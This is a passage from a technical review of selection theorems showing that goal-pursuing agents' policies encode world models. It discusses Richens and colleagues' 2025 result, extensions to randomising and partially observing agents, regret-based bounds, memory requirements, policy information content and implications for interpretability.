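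The theorem gives little information about rare events. Suppose the button has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a fire. In fifty trials there is a 95% chance of no fire, so an optimal agent bets on "at most zero" from the start and the observer records a probability of zero. An agent that thought fires were impossible would place the same bets. The two agents' bets would first differ at about 700 trials, or a depth of about 1,400. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited depth or some failures need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to learn from an agent's policy what it knows about unlikely accidents.

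### Agents that look one step ahead

The main theorem's bound is useless at depth 1. The paper's second theorem shows that if an agent is optimal for goals that must come true at the very next step, its policy places no bound on any individual transition probability. A better proof therefore could not give a useful bound for these agents.

For each set of target states, the policy picks an action that is at least as likely as any other to lead there. The proof uses a second environment where all the actions have the same effects. Every policy is optimal there, including this one, whatever the shared probabilities are, so an observer who sees only the policy can't rule out any of them. The observer can learn comparisons, such as that the left-hand button is at least as likely to open the door as the right-hand one, but not whether either button works nine times in ten or one time in ten.

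The umbrella agent from the 2024 theorem also made a single immediate decision, and yet it gave away the chance of rain, because the observer could announce a lottery with known odds. In the 2025 setting the observer can't alter the environment and has only its own unknown chances to work with. One chance can be measured against another, but measuring it against a number takes repeated trials, and those take depth. So the second theorem doesn't show that short-sighted agents can do without a world model in general. It shows that they can if their environment never changes. (Goals of depth 1 with no deadline fall between the two theorems.)

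### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random behaviour that ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. They then tried to recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agents' policies.

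They used a simpler procedure with weaker error bounds, which compares unbroken runs of successes and failures. In the reset button example, the agent chooses between ten failures in a row, which has a probability of 0.028, and some number of successes in a row. Two successes have a probability of 0.09 and three have 0.027, so an optimal agent switches to failures when the number of successes reaches three. The observer assumes the two runs would be equally likely at 2.5 successes, solves P^2.5 = (1 − P)^10, and gets 0.28. Each goal contains only two sequences, so the problem of astronomically long goals doesn't arise.

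At every depth, the agents failed some goals completely. Their worst-case δ was therefore 1, and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. This matches the rate in the theorem, with an average in place of the worst case. Nayebi (2026) later proved theorems that start from average regret, in *What Capable Agents Must Know*.

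The result is less surprising given that each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training record and planned with that estimate. The extraction procedure used only the policy, but the policy was based on an explicit model. For the agents trained for 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, then levelled off at 0.031 with deeper goals. Those agents had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. So the procedure probably recovered the agents' estimates almost exactly, with most of the remaining error coming from the estimates themselves.

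The paper has a variant of the theorem that fits this case. If the agent's failure rate is low by the standard of its own model, whether or not that model is right, the same algorithm returns the agent's model to within the same error. This could help to find where an agent is mistaken, but it can't help to prove that an agent has a model, because it assumes that it has one. The experiment shows that the extraction works on imperfect agents, but it doesn't test whether a model-free agent would turn out to contain a model, which was the question Brooks had raised. For that question, the paper relies on the theorem and concludes that there is no model-free path to a general agent. Model-free *training* remains possible on this view, but if it produced an agent that met the theorem's conditions, the agent's policy would still contain the transition probabilities.

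### New goals and new environments

The 2025 theorem recovers a model that contains less than the 2024 theorem's, so it does not replace the earlier result. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in the same environment.

For example, suppose the state of the world includes whether a patient has the disease and whether they have the fever, and the disease causes the fever within a single time step. To plan for any goal, a doctor needs only the probability of each combination tomorrow, given the patient's state and treatment today. Almost any set of these probabilities is compatible with the disease causing the fever, and also with the fever causing the disease. The doctor can therefore plan optimally for every goal without knowing which is the cause. But if someone starts suppressing fevers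 across the whole ward, the doctor needs to know, because the disease will become rarer only if the fever causes it.

Transition probabilities still contain some causal information, because they give the effects of the agent's own actions. If a fever-suppressing drug is among the doctor's treatments, the model includes its effect on the disease. The paper leaves open how much causal knowledge an agent needs to pursue many goals.

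### Many goals and many games

The paper criticizes the good regulator theorem, citing Wentworth on the problem of constant policies, and doesn't consider a deterministic policy meaningful evidence of a model. Its own theorem assumes determinism only for convenience. A constant policy would do badly at the goals in this theorem. If the robot always bet on "at most r", then at r = 0 its chance of success would be only about 3% of the best achievable, so its failure rate would be at least 97%.

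They cite *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* only for this criticism and don't discuss the repair Wentworth offered there, although their theorem relies on much the same idea. LessWrong readers don't seem to have taken up the connection either, and the forum appears to have said little about the 2025 paper by name. Dozens of posts and comments had linked to Wentworth's repair by December 2025, but none of the posts' titles referred to the new paper.

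The goal in the 2025 theorem plays the same role as the game in Wentworth's. The reset-button robot faces a bet at every value of r, much as his regulator might face a bet on rain at any odds. In both cases the variety of tasks requires the agent to know the probability, because two agents with different probabilities in mind would have to act differently in at least one task.

Richens and colleagues extend this idea by allowing failures, where Wentworth required perfectly optimal play. They also show how finely goals of a given depth separate one probability from another. They put no limit on memory, so the theorem covers an agent that keeps its entire history. They also provide an algorithm that an observer could run on the policy.

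The theorems also differ in what the agent has to know. The 2025 agent sees the full state, so it doesn't need a posterior like the one stored in memory in Wentworth's theorem. The 2025 theorem concerns the laws by which one state leads to another. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent with only a partial view, the kind Wentworth's theorem was designed for, would have to learn about the variables hidden from it.

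Because the theorem drops the memory bottleneck, it can't show where in the agent this information is stored. Richens and colleagues state that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, and they make no claim about whether the agent uses it, for example in planning. Dalcy's objection to the 2024 theorem therefore applies here too.

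## Weaker assumptions and claims about internal state, 2025 to 2026

The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that never randomises, sees the full state of its environment and keeps to the same failure rate on every goal up to some depth. Few trained systems are like this. Many choose actions at random with learned probabilities, and a robot's camera shows only part of a room. In 2026 several researchers asked how much of the result still holds without these assumptions, and what it then implies about an agent's memory and internals.

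### Agents that randomise

Cifuentes (2026) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent with a failure rate δ below one half must learn its environment even if it randomises.

The limit is one half because a robot can keep its failure rate that low by tossing a coin. In the ten-trial bet on the reset button, the chances of "at most r" and "more than r" successes add up to 1, so a robot that tosses a coin to choose between them succeeds half the time, whatever the button's true probability. Its bets therefore give no information about that probability.

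An agent with a lower failure rate must pick the better side of a bet more than half the time when that side is likely enough to win. Let F be the probability that the better side wins. An agent that picks this side no more than half the time succeeds at most half the time, but an agent with failure rate δ must succeed at least (1 − δ)F of the time. So the agent must favour the better side once F exceeds 1/(2(1 − δ)), which is 0.625 when δ is 0.2. If the button works with probability 0.3, F exceeds this threshold at every r except 2, where F is 0.617. The robot therefore starts to favour "at most r" at either 2 or 3, close to where an optimal robot switches.

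The guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent. With fifty trials and a δ of 0.4, the bound on the error is about 0.17 instead of 0.08, and it grows without limit as δ approaches one half. Cifuentes finds this natural, because randomised methods often require less understanding. For example, a fast randomised test for prime numbers uses simpler facts about arithmetic than the best-known deterministic one.

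Cifuentes also proved a bound for simpler goals, much like those in the 2025 experiment. Each goal involves only two sequences, an unbroken run of successes or an unbroken run of failures, compared with 1,024 in the ten-trial bet. An optimal robot chooses two successes over ten failures, but ten failures over three successes, which puts the button's probability between 0.245 and 0.302. Against a hundred failures, it switches between 29 and 30 successes, which puts the probability between 0.297 and 0.302. For runs of length n, the error shrinks like log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of the general 2025 bound.

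These simpler goals are worse at revealing rare events. The counting bets needed about 700 trials to distinguish an agent that knows of the one-in-a-thousand chance of fire from one that thinks fires are impossible. If the choice is between one fire and a run without fires, both agents choose the same option until the run is about 6,900 trials long. The proof for two-sequence goals also covers only deterministic agents, so Cifuentes has no single theorem for an agent that both randomises and can handle only these simpler goals.

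### Average performance instead of worst-case performance

Cifuentes still requires a bounded failure rate on every goal in the set. The agents in the 2025 experiment failed some goals completely, so no theorem with this requirement applies to them. Nayebi requires only low average regret over a set of bets, and also allows randomising. He presents his results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense.

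He starts from how much a wrong bet lowers the agent's success rate. Suppose one side has a chance of 0.85 and the other 0.15, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w. Its regret, the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible, is then w × 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82w. If its regret on this bet is 0.08, it picks the wrong side about 10% of the time. For a bet of 0.52 against 0.48, the regret is only 0.077w, so even an agent that always picks the wrong side has a regret below 0.08. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can pick the wrong side of a lopsided bet, but not of a close one. Close bets occur only when r is near the expected number of successes, and their share of all bets shrinks as the number of trials grows. An observer can still estimate the probability by adding up how often the agent bets on "more than r".

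However, averaging weakens the guarantee. In the 2025 theorem, the error goes to zero as goals get deeper, for any fixed δ below 1. In Nayebi's bound, only one of the two terms shrinks with depth, and the other is larger than the average regret.

Averaging regret over transitions also allows trivial agents to score well. Nayebi remarks that constant policies fail once a task demands many steps, but how badly they fail depends on the size of the environment. With 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states sum to 1, so the average transition probability is 0.05. A robot that always bets on "at most r" is wrong only when r is below the expected number of successes. For deep goals, that happens in about 5% of bets, so its average regret is about 0.05. With a million states, it would be about one in a million. A low average over all transitions is therefore evidence of a model only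 if it is small compared with one divided by the number of states. Nayebi's theorems about hidden states avoid this problem by requiring enough lopsided bets in both directions.

He also shows that even optimal performance doesn't guarantee some kinds of causal knowledge. For example, two machines might each have two buttons that work half the time. In the first machine, a hidden coin flip determines whether both buttons would work or neither would, while in the second it determines which one would work. If someone presses the left button and it works, the right one would also have worked in the first machine but not in the second. But the transition probabilities are the same in both machines, so an agent can pursue every goal optimally without knowing what would have happened if it had pressed the other button.

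### Agents that cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues had left open what an agent with a partial view must learn. Cifuentes shows that a robot with a low failure rate must bet as though it knew the 0.3, even if its sensors always give the same reading and it never knows where it is. Such a robot can still press buttons at random. Because every state is reachable and there is no deadline, it will eventually have pressed reset on the jammed machine ten times, and each of those presses works with probability 0.3, as before. The best achievable chance for each side of the bet therefore stays the same.

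Cifuentes traces this oddity to the goals, which still refer to the true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to observations, a robot whose readings never changed could be optimal while knowing nothing about its environment. He adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false, since wandering at random would no longer be the best plan. It is also hard to see how such a robot could have learned the 0.3 unless it was told during training which bets it had won.

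Nayebi instead has the agent bet on what it will observe. Each bet specifies a sequence of actions and an event, such as a green light after the third action. The agent reports whether it expects the event, carries out the actions and wins if it was right.

At even odds, these bets can reveal very little. Nayebi's counterexample amounts to a machine that either always works or never works, and the robot can't tell which until it has acted once. If the probability that the machine works is anywhere between one half and 1, the optimal robot bets on exactly those events that would happen with a working machine. It therefore makes the same bets whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Repeated trials, which the 2025 proof relied on, don't help here because the first result determines all the later ones.

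The observer has to vary the odds to tell 0.6 from 0.9. Suppose the robot can either bet that the machine works or enter a lottery with a 75% chance of winning the same prize. An optimal robot takes the lottery if the probability is 0.6 and bets on the machine if it is 0.9. If the observer offers ten lotteries, with chances from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, the robot prefers the machine to six of them at 0.6 and to nine at 0.9. The announced lottery in the 2024 proof and the varied odds in Wentworth's rain example serve the same purpose.

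For K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For an optimal agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05. But at an average regret of 0.01, the bound on the typical error never falls below about 0.14, however many lotteries the observer offers.

### What memory has to keep apart

Bets at even odds are enough to prove a result about memory. Suppose two histories end with the same green light. In the first, an engineer has replaced a fuse, and pressing start will work with probability 0.9. In the second, nobody has replaced the fuse, and pressing start will work with probability 0.2. A robot whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way after both. If it always bets that the machine will start, its regret is zero after the first history and 0.75 after the second, or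 0.375 on average. Betting the other way, or mixing the two bets, gives a higher average regret.

Nayebi generalises this into a lower bound on regret. If cases like the fuse made up a tenth of the evaluation, a robot that merged all of them would have an average regret of at least 0.0375. An agent with less regret must distinguish between some of these histories, and as its regret goes to zero it must distinguish between all histories that require confidently different bets.

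Wentworth reached a similar conclusion by assuming a memory bottleneck and a penalty for storing information. Nayebi needs neither assumption, but his theorem gives only a minimum for what memory must retain. He defines "memory" as any summary of the history on which the agent's bets depend, and this can be the complete history. An agent that keeps a full transcript and rereads it before every bet therefore satisfies the theorem without storing any conclusion about the fuse. Two agents' memories have to match, up to a relabelling, only if neither agent keeps unnecessary distinctions.

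He also derives what he calls "informational modularity", and variables that track which regime the agent is in. He compares these variables to functional primitives of emotion. Both labels suggest more than he proves. If bets come in separate blocks, an agent with low regret must remember what each block requires, but a single undivided memory could hold all of it. If a button works on the day shift but fails on the night shift, the robot needs only one bit of memory to track which regime it is in. These results don't provide the theorems about separate modules that Wentworth had hoped for.

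### One policy for one reward

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) studied an agent with one goal instead of many. The agent maximises a reward that depends on the state, summed or averaged over time. They returned to optimal, deterministic agents that see the full state, and excluded policies with memory. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy in an environment with n states and m actions carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the transition probabilities.

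With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits of information. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters, since the 20 next-state probabilities for each state and action must sum to 1. The policy therefore provides about a fortieth of a bit per parameter.

The proof compares volumes in the space of possible environments. The observer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every set of transition probabilities as equally likely. With m actions in each of n states, there are mⁿ policies. If a policy is optimal in one environment, swapping the effects of its action and another action in some state makes the policy that takes the other action there optimal. Swapping preserves volume, so each policy must be optimal in an equal share of the space. (Ties between policies take up no volume.) Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to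 1/mⁿ of the original volume, a gain of log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

For a machine that is either jammed or running, with two buttons and a reward for running, this comes to two bits. From them, the observer can work out which button is more likely to leave the machine running from each state, but not the probability for either button.

A list of n choices among m actions can carry at most n log₂ m bits, so by this measure an optimal policy has no redundancy. Even an optimal policy that presses the same button in all 20 states carries the full 46 bits. A broken controller that can only press that button would behave identically, but an observer would learn nothing from its behaviour. The optimal policy is informative because the observer knows that some process picked it for its performance.

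Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any prior that is unchanged by relabeling the actions. Real observers often don't have such a prior, because they already know something about what each action does. For example, people expect a car's accelerator, not its brake, to speed it up. Someone who already knows that a shut sluice gate keeps the field dry learns nothing from seeing that the optimal regulator shuts it.

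In 2004, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved that an agent taking a single action needs at least one bit of information about the state for each bit of entropy it removes beyond what the best policy that ignores the state could remove. In 2026, a fellow at Dovetail, Altair's research group, extended the bound to agents that steer outcomes towards a chosen goal distribution, adding a correction term.

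### From the policy to the activations

*General agents contain world models* draws a conclusion for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A network's activations, the numbers its units compute as it runs, determine what it does, so if the policy contains a model of the environment, the activations must encode one too.

Interpretability researchers usually start with a network's activations, as in the Othello experiment. They may train a probe, a small separate model, to predict some feature from the activations, and then test the result by altering that feature inside the network. Richens and colleagues see several advantages in using the policy instead. Their method works when the activations are private, and it leaves no doubt about whether the knowledge was in the network or in the probe. It also recovers how the environment changes, whereas probes typically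 recover its current state. But they concede that probing may succeed with an agent that has an accurate model of its environment but plans badly, because its policy may not reflect that model.

They also suspect that the alteration test is circular. By the 2024 theorem, an agent that adapts correctly to such changes must already have a causal model, so one can't assume the adaptation to prove that the agent has a model. This criticism seems too harsh on the Othello researchers, who observed the adaptation rather than assuming it.

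The step from policy to activations is valid, but it guarantees only that the information is there. On any single bet, the activations need only determine one choice, such as "more than 2". The reset button's 0.3 describes the pattern of choices across different values of r, and it need not appear in the activations during any one bet. Dalcy's objection therefore applies inside the network too. Only a network that computed every bet from a stored 0.3 would have a component that someone could find, read and edit to change all the bets at once.

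Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, treat the model as an observer's interpretation from the start. They prove that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. They accept that the model may be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret the always-shut sluice gate as having a single, unchanging belief that the river may be at any height.

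Finding a legible model in a real network is a separate problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic had shifted its interpretability team from trying to fully understand networks' mechanisms towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. However, his figure of 99 to 100% for a network's last layer comes from image models, which don't pursue multi-step goals.
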